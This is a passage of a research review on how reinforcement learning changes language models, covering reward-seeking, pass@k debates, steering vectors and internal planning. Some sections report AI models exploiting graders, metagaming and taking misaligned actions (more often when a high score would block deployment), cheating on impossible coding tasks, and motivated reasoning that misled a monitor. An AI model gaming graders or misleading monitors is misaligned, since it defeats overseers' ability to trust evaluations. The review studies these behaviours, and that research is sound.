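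For its system card, or safety report, on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and checked the results with probes, simple classifiers trained on that activity. Unspoken awareness was concentrated in certain coding environments, especially those where a model could easily exploit the grader. According to a summary of the card by Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor, about 24% of training episodes in high-risk coding environments showed unspoken awareness, and in 6% the model was trying to exploit the grader.

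Usually this awareness seemed to be only a background belief that a grader would see the work. To find out whether it affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with it. The model then did less of what graders reward and its training reward fell, so the awareness was influencing the model. But the habits that weakened mainly concerned style and presentation, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misconduct. The activity was also weaker in deployment than in the relevant training environments.

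These findings support the o3 result in one respect, since they show that a model's representation of its grader can influence the model's behaviour. They don't measure reward-seeking, because none of them comes from a case where the grader's wishes conflicted with anyone else's.

### Reasoning towards the rewarded answer

The reasons a model writes out may be excuses for behaviour that training has already fixed. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to reason before answering, and rewarded each version for one kind of choice. Different versions learned to prefer safe options, to prefer risky ones, to take a smaller benefit now, to wait for a larger one, or to comply with harmful requests. After each round of training, the researchers tested the models with written principles that called for the opposite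 behaviour.

The models increasingly disregarded the principles while arguing that they were following them, which Howe and Carroll call motivated reasoning. In one test, a model trained to play safe was told to maximise the payoff and accept risks. It had to choose between a garden that might contain treasure and a grove certain to contain useful tools. It chose the grove, arguing that the certainty of finding tools was the highest reward. A model trained to take risks made the opposite choice under cautious instructions, with equally strained arguments.

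A second language model, acting as a monitor, caught much of the motivated reasoning. But it had missed about 20% with an earlier version of its instructions, and with the later version it raised many false alarms. In a few cases, the reasoning persuaded the monitor that an answer was correct when it plainly broke the principles. When the monitor couldn't see the reasoning, it recognised that the same answers broke them.

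Howe and Carroll's result is better evidence of a habit than of reward-seeking. A Llama model that had learned to prefer safe options could make the same choices without considering a grader, and its written arguments might only reconcile the habit with the instructions. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, which a fixed habit would not explain. Reinforcement learning may well produce both habits and reward-seeking, with the small model and narrow training in Howe and Carroll's experiment favouring habit.

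### Better aims or better guesses?

Reinforcement learning can also reward the conduct that developers want. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes the OpenAI experiment in which a model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations. The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement-learning mixture with realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. For comparison, they gave a second model the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

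The gains did not depend on practising the subjects in the evaluations. When the researchers limited the new 5% to conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The conversations alone did not explain the gains, because a model that trained on the same conversations but was rewarded instead for general helpfulness and following instructions showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations.

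The training may have given the model better aims. Alternatively, the model may have already wanted approval and learned from the training that graders like honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward. The control experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the choice of reward would matter under both. The transfer from health to programming can't distinguish them either, since a model could apply the belief that graders reward honesty to any subject.

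Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to push the model into misbehaving, which is a somewhat better test. When a prompt told both models to give bad medical guidance, the comparison model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. This is consistent with the trait-trained model caring more about giving good advice, but also with it suspecting that the prompt is a trap. Further training on bad medical advice also did less damage to the trait-trained model, but in that experiment the researchers compared it with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so any reinforcement learning might have had this effect.

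The results of o3's own alignment training give some reason for caution. In the log scenario, OpenAI found that misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of attempts to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. On an impossible programming task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a scenario where a high test score would prevent the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

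The contrastive method could help show whether trait training improved the model's aims or only its guesses about what the grader rewards. Researchers could fine-tune copies of the trait-trained model and its comparison model on the documents about honesty and finishing tasks, then give them the Broken Promises task. If its aims had improved, the trait-trained model should keep its promise about as often whichever behaviour it believed the grader rewarded. If only its guesses had improved, it should start breaking the promise once it believed the grader rewarded only finishing.

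## What does reinforcement learning change inside the model?

Over one training run, o3 gave increasing weight to its grader, but behavioural tests can't show what changed inside the model. Reinforcement learning might build new mechanisms for solving problems and pursuing goals, or it might make a model use mechanisms already in its base model more often and at better moments. Studies of small open models mostly support the second account when reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model. The evidence is different for models that first learned to imitate a stronger reasoner, as OLMo 3 did.

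### Reliability and reach

Researchers often test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 96% of sets of 64 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 80% per attempt, the model has become far more reliable on a problem it could already solve.

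*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The mathematics models were versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained with GRPO directly after pretraining. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

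A model can improve on single attempts but get worse when allowed many attempts if training narrows the range of solutions it tries. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After training, the model solves one problem 80% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate per attempt has risen from 5% to 40%. With 64 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve 96% of the problems on average, and the trained model only 50%.

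Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes good solutions more likely without adding new ones, and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. They also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probabilities to the reasoning that the trained models wrote. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, could expand the range of problems it can solve.

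A base model might also reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read each model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model had valid solutions to 5 of 6, and the trained model to 4 of 6.

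### Stricter scoring and longer training

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think luck matters more than this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. They count an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. A small DeepSeek model judged each piece of reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

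The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as before. Under the stricter rule, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on two easier problem sets, and there was none on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

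The two teams' findings on AIME 2024 are hard to reconcile. Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a handful of problems, and Wen and colleagues relied on a language model to judge long mathematical arguments.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely on average, provided that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose the model reasons correctly in 20% of attempts, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The average advantage is then +1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. This is the selection argument applied to correct reasoning, and it only works if the model already reasons correctly in some attempts. The result is therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' view.

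Reinforcement learning also does not fully correct the model's reasoning. After 180 steps of a training run by Wen and colleagues, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

Other researchers suspect that the early experiments stopped too soon. Wen and colleagues report that ProRL, a 2025 study of longer training, found new patterns of reasoning but also a loss in pass@k. ProRL suggested that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and made too few updates for real exploration. Wen and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues, who reported gains in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, including a lasting gap on recent programming problems, where guessing rarely works.

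The dispute continued in June 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose full title ends "Beyond the Base Model". In October, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported new figures for two Qwen3 base models and the versions the researchers had trained with GRPO. They drew 512 answers from each of the smaller models to estimate the share of 120 AIME problems it could solve.

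| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 60.6% | 66.8% |

Both base models needed about 256 attempts to match the trained models. Zhang and colleagues scored only the final answers, and random guessing would solve about 23% of AIME problems in that many attempts. So most of the gain on mathematics seems to come from more reliably solving problems the base models could already solve, and it remains unclear whether training also lets them solve new ones.

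Training models as agents may do more to expand the range of problems they can solve. Yue and colleagues suggest this themselves, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* found that trained agents kept their lead over their base models even when both had many attempts. The line between solving problems more reliably and solving new ones is not sharp. Given enough attempts, a program that picked words at random would solve every problem, so whether a base model can already solve a problem is a matter of degree.

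### Steering the base model

Pass@k measures only the model's outputs. Other researchers have looked at the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of the network. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations to change what the model does.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, wanted to separate a model's ability to do a step of reasoning, such as checking a result, from its ability to do it at the right time. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 categories, based on patterns in its activations. For each category, they trained a steering vector that pushed the base model towards that kind of step. They then had the base model write the answers. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens,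 they used the reasoning model's activations to choose a category and added the matching vector to the base model.

The researchers tried this on nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the four pairs where the training consisted only of reinforcement learning, steering about 5–12% of the base model's tokens closed an average of 76% of its gap with the reasoning model on three mathematics tests. On GSM8K, for example, the largest base model scored 69.5% alone and 95.5% with steering, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model.

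Controls on two of these pairs suggest that the choice of category matters. When the researchers picked categories at random, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. When they used random vectors instead, the base model did worse than with no steering.

However, on the two harder tests, the larger pairs, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, recovered only 49–60% of the gap, compared with the average of 76%. This account may therefore fail to explain up to half of what reinforcement learning taught these models. The base model also had a lot of help, because the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens and ran the reasoning model throughout.

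Steering worked much less well for models that had learned by imitation. It recovered about 10% of the gap, on average, for four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and about 20% for QwQ-32B, which had supervised training on worked reasoning and then reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches a model new ways to reason, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches it when to use the ones it has. They acknowledge that their vectors may instead be bad at capturing what imitation changes. Either way, the QwQ result is a reason not to extend the claim about reinforcement learning to the whole path from a base model to a finished reasoning model, because many developers include a supervised stage along the way.

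Backtracking, where a model drops one approach and tries another, seems to combine mechanisms already in the base model with ones added by later training. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into it. They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model, averaged the base model's activations from shortly before each backtracking step, and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in the activations.

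Adding a direction taken from the base model to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. This direction worked about as well as one taken from the reasoning model itself, but neither made the base model backtrack. It seems that the base model already represented something relevant, such as doubt about the current approach, and that training then connected it to backtracking.

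This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that, for the same two models, steering the base model closed almost none of the gap. The evidence is limited to one model, which learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The direction was also active in many places where no backtracking followed, so it is probably only one of several causes of backtracking.

### How little has to change

Researchers can also train steering vectors by reinforcement learning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze all the parameters of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained only one added vector per layer. The model averaged 42.9% on six mathematics tests with these vectors, compared with 43.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning on all its parameters.

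The untrained model scored 14.3% when the researchers sampled its answers with a good deal of randomness, and 24.8% when it always chose its most probable next token. That change closes about a third of the gap to the trained model without any training, so the 14.3% baseline makes the gain from training look larger than it was.

A vector in the last layer alone closed about half of the gap. It mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Putting "To" at the start of the untrained model's answers gave about three quarters of that benefit. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B, though the vector helped it much less.

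The model adds the same vectors at every token, whatever the problem, so the vectors can hardly contain a method for solving competition mathematics. They must work by changing how the model uses mechanisms it already has.

Ordinary reinforcement learning may also leave much of a model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues cite Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), who found that its updates are concentrated in small subsets of the model's parameters, called subnetworks. But a small update can have large effects, as the steering vectors show, so the size of an update is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour will change.

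Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, identified the attention heads that contributed to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers after every 100 training steps. During supervised training, many new heads became active and most stayed active. During GRPO, fewer new heads appeared, and the set of active heads kept changing as the reward rose and fell. The researchers interpret this as a search for better ways to use existing pathways.

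Park and colleagues' evidence that new attention heads improve reasoning is mixed. They switched off some of the new heads in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The larger model's score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%, and its scores on two of the other three tests also rose slightly. Park and colleagues found the heads by comparing the openings of the reasoning model's answers with those of the base model's, so some of the heads may control style rather than reasoning.

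### Replacing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly which changes account for the higher scores. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on competition mathematics, without a supervised stage, so the trained model differed from the base model only in reinforcement learning. Training raised the success rate from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each. It also changed the model's style. Its answers became twice as long, usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", and used "Wait" about 5.7 times each instead of 0.3.

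The researchers then had the two models write answers together. At each step, both models read the unfinished answer, and each picks its most probable next token. If the picks match, the base model writes the next token, sampling as it normally would. If they differ, the trained model's pick goes into the answer.

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 in an average answer. The combination solved 18.4% of problems per attempt, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, an easier test, the same procedure recovered all of the gain for this pair, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

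Several simpler changes to the base model recovered much less.

| How the answers were written | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| As above, but with the base model's own most probable token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
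| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Starting with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain, which fits what Sinii and colleagues found for "To". A base model has learned from many kinds of text, and the first word may indicate which kind to continue. The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points, more than half of the gain.

Training seems to do more than make the base model's likely outputs even likelier. In the third row of the table, the base model's most probable tokens were much less useful than the trained model's. The researchers also tried power sampling, which favours answers that already have a high probability under the base model. With the setting they used, an answer that was twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This recovered 18–27% of the gain on MATH-500 and brought no consistent improvement on AIME. It also produced more answers that ended in repetition,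 so part of its failure may be due to the sampling method.

The fixed rule for "Wait" shows that imitating the trained model's habits isn't enough. It inserted the word where the base model was about to start a new section after a formula, whether or not anything needed checking, and success fell by more than half. Words such as "Wait" and "Alright" also made up only about 2% of the trained model's replacements in 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had always failed. Three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

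### What a replaced token can do

One AIME problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions form two families, with 67 pairs in one and 51 in the other. The pair (0, 0) belongs to both, so the answer is 117 rather than 118. The base model failed in all 16 attempts, answering 118 in two of them. The trained model succeeded in 15 attempts and the combination in 10.

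One of the combined answers had reached the total of 118. The base model would have begun a new section there, but the trained model supplied the word "Wait" instead. The next step was to check whether any pair belonged to both families. The base model wrote most of this check, found the overlap and gave the right answer. It was already able to do the check, although it never did so in its own attempts.

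Another problem was about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The combined answer assumed that the diagonals lay along the axes. The trained model again supplied "Wait", and the text that followed correctly raised doubt about whether the assumption was necessary, but the answer kept the assumption and was wrong. Neither model solved this problem in any attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the base model's uncertainty predicts well where training has changed it. A classifier using only the base model's confidence and similar signals ranked the most altered positions above the others about 97% of the time. The decision points were therefore fairly easy to find, and the harder part was choosing well at them. This qualifies the claim that reinforcement learning teaches a model "when" to reason. The control with random categories in Venhoff and colleagues' experiments also showed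 that it mattered which kind of step the base model took at a given moment.

This doesn't mean that the base model had 96% of the ability. The trained model read every word of each answer and could intervene about 250 times. If a grandmaster chose two of a beginner's fifty moves, those two might decide the game, but the beginner would still not be a grandmaster. However, the beginner would have to play the other 48 moves well enough to win, and the base model did most of the calculation itself.

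The combination also solved more problems than the trained model when both had 256 attempts, 67.5% compared with 61.4%. The trained model's choices therefore helped with problems it did not solve by itself, perhaps because the base model's writing was more varied. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not show that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never have produced.

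### From solving problems to pursuing goals

Although these studies measured correct answers rather than goals, they suggest how reinforcement learning could make an agent more goal-directed without developing many new mechanisms inside the model. Even if an agent already knew how to continue past an obstacle, training it to give up less often would help it finish many more long tasks.

A few choices could also change the goal an agent pursues over a long episode. When the spreadsheet agent gets its first error, it might write that it should tell the user, or that the total must be somewhere in the invoices. Like the agents in *Inherited Goal Drift*, it may then continue in the direction its context suggests. Training could have a similar effect if it made agents slightly more likely to consider what the grader rewards, since base models have already been trained on text about graders and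 rewards.

If this is right, it is not very reassuring that the base model could already produce a behaviour. An agent that gets round a restriction once in 1,000 attempts is very different from one that does so half the time, even if both are capable of it. Pass@k would show almost no difference between them at large k, but a deployed agent usually acts only once.

The token-replacement method could test these ideas. Researchers could give tasks with obstacles and restrictions to checkpoints of an agent from before and after reinforcement learning, and replace the earlier checkpoint's choices with the later one's only where the two disagree. If a few replacements were enough to make the earlier checkpoint persist or break a rule, reinforcement learning would have changed mainly those decisions. If even many replacements had little effect, the later checkpoint would probably have learned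 something that replacing individual choices can't transfer.

These results may not hold for the most capable agents. The models in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters, most come from the Qwen family, and nearly all the tests are mathematics problems that a model answers in a single response. Leading developers train agents on far more varied tasks and much longer episodes. That training could produce internal mechanisms that a few hundred steps of GRPO on mathematics would not. Some of what a recent base model has before reinforcement learning may come from the worked solutions that developers add during midtraining.

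## Do reasoning models plan or search internally?

A model can make better choices at a few decision points without comparing alternatives, since it could have learned a habit of producing the right word at each one. Internal optimization, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, requires a search. A reasoning model could carry out that search in its activations or in its chain of thought.

The model produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers, and several options could compete in the activations during that pass. Later tokens can draw on activations from earlier ones, so a plan can last longer than a single pass. But the number of layers limits how many sequential steps of calculation the model can do before it produces the next token. The chain of thought doesn't have this limit, so the model can use it to write down an option, work out where it leads, drop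 it and write down another.

A probe that predicts a model's later actions from its current activations is some evidence of an internal plan, but the probe may rely on information that the model never uses. Researchers can test this by altering the supposed plan and checking whether the action changes to match. Showing that a model searches requires more evidence, such as several options that are active at once until one displaces the others. In a chain of thought, the options are visible, so researchers need to find out whether the written comparison determines what the model does.

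### Reading a plan from a game-playing network

The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) examines a small network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network has three layers, which run three times before each move, and it keeps memory between moves. Its designers gave it no simulator of the game and no planning procedure.

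The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of facts about individual squares, such as "the next box to leave this square will go left". They trained a linear probe to predict these facts from the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square. It did far better than a probe given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what the probe was predicting. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

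The network built several routes at a time, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, it first laid out a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, its plans became more accurate.

To test whether the plans affected the moves, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They changed its activations so that the plan avoided the short route and started along the long one. For comparison, they also changed the activations by a similar amount in random directions.

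| Layer changed | Player took the long route | With random changes | Box took the long route | With random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Bush and colleagues also found that, among checkpoints from the first fifth of training, those whose plans a probe could read more accurately solved more extra levels when given time to think. In this network, reinforcement learning produced internal planning that was absent at the start of training.

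### How the network chooses between routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design builds its plans. The network's memory consists of grids the size of the board, called channels. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

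Learned connections between the channels extend each route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same connections carry back along the route, weakening it until an alternative can replace it. If two routes leave a box in different directions, each direction suppresses the other, and the stronger one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, the network represented both at first, then only one. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

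Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose objective differs slightly from its reward. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, so shorter solutions earn more. But the values in the path channels don't reflect a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route is the first to connect the box to the target. The researchers used this fact to make the network take the longer of two routes.

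The evidence for search is very strong, since the network represents alternative plans, discards bad ones and acts on the one that wins. It is more debatable whether the network has an "explicitly represented" objective, because its preferences come partly from how fast routes grow and which directions suppress others, rather than from a score for each complete plan. Even so, the network fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer much better than anything researchers have found in a language model.

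Sokoban may be unusually favourable to internal search, because players who don't think ahead do badly and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network with a different design and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

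Researchers often study planning in language models with rhyming couplets, because the first line restricts how the second can end. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the model end the line with an unrelated word, such as "green", by inserting that word's representation.

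This small example includes a readable plan, two candidates, and an intervention that changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. But Lindsey and colleagues had only a few examples, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the model.

Maar and colleagues ran a simpler test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added that difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

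To check that the rest of the line had changed too, the researchers removed the first line and the final rhyme and had the model fill in the last word again. It chose a word with the new rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers steered a model's answer to a question from a noun that takes "an" to one that takes "a", the model became more likely to write "a" before the noun. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, even small ones.

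### How far ahead do the plans reach?

The word "universal" may be too strong. In most of the models, steering worked well only on the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there may only change which word the model later attends to when it produces the rhyme. A model that had planned the rhyme should also represent it at another position, such as the line break.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%). It had almost no effect in the other models, although the probe could often predict the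 rhyme in those models too. They continued to rely on the original rhyme word.

The two studies largely agree on the measurements. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. The studies disagree mainly about how much counts as planning.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. A model counts as planning a word only if it represents that word in advance, and if suppressing the representation changes the next word, changes something between there and the planned word, and removes the planned word itself. Given the carrot line, Gemma 2 2B ended with "a crunchy habit", but its representations of "habit" affected the text only at the last moment, which Nainani and colleagues call improvisation. A small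 model could meet the looser standard and fail this one if it kept track of the sound it needed without choosing a word in advance.

The same model did plan on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second item, which requires the number 1 near the end of the command, since Python counts from 0. The model already represented the "1" eight tokens earlier, when it was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The model improvised on other tasks, and sometimes it switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

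There is less evidence of such plans in ordinary text. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict upcoming tokens in varied documents, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes were trained only to predict exact tokens, so they could have missed a general idea of what to say next. But these results give no reason to think that language models usually plan whole paragraphs in detail.

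### Unspoken steps in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes at that point or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

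J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position, and E is an average over positions and 1,000 varied prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps like this produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

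The lens also showed a planned rhyme. After a line ending in "night", the model was going to end the next line with "coming fight". Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" produced "morning light", so changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it.

Some of these hidden calculations take several steps. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 calculated 3² − 2 while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", neither of which appeared in the text.

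These experiments are good evidence that a language model can reason through several steps in its activations, and that these steps affect its answer. They are much weaker evidence of search, because each step leads towards a single answer and doesn't compete with alternatives. In one experiment, the model had to repeat or switch its last choice, depending on whether the result had made it "happy" or "sad". Only the appropriate strategy showed up strongly in the lens's output. But the lens could have missed some competing plans, because it finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token.

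### A reasoning model in a grid

None of this work tested an agent that reasons at length before acting. Arghal and colleagues tested one, GPT-OSS-20B, the model that picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. In a further test, two equally short routes led to the target, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt.

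In the main experiments, the model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on familiar layouts.

The researchers then tried to decode the grid's layout from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural-network probe identified about 70–75% of squares correctly. On 11 × 11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurry, especially for walls, but the estimated positions of the agent and the target were on average less than two squares off.

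An agent with a faulty map can make a wrong move while still heading for where the map shows the target. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. This suggests that many of its failures come from misperceiving the grid rather than from not pursuing the target. But some of these moves may fit the decoded map by chance, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

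To look for plans, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder had to predict all ten at once so that it could not work out later moves from its own earlier predictions. The best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time using activations from after it. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activations were more informative. The decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time and all of the first seven right 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0.1% and 0.006% for random guessing.

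The model seems to start with a rough idea of the route, and reasoning shifts its activations towards the next move. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell during reasoning, from 75% to 60%. But the evidence for long plans is weak, since more than nine in ten of the five-move predictions were wrong even before reasoning. Routes through a grid also often continue in the same direction, so a decoder that picked up only the target's rough location could beat random guessing without finding a plan.

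Attempts to alter the model's internal representation of the grid were also much less successful than in Sokoban. The researchers took activations from a grid with the agent or target in a different place and copied them into the current run. Changing a single layer at the positions they had used for decoding had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activations at every layer, either for the text of the grid or for the token just before the move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this result doesn't isolate a plan.

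### Does training to reason make a difference?

GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, but Arghal and colleagues did not compare it with a version that had no reasoning training. They leave other kinds of training to future work. The other language-model studies don't make this comparison either.

| Study | Models | Trained to reason? | Earlier stage of training compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | No |
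| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | No | Yes, base with instruction-tuned |
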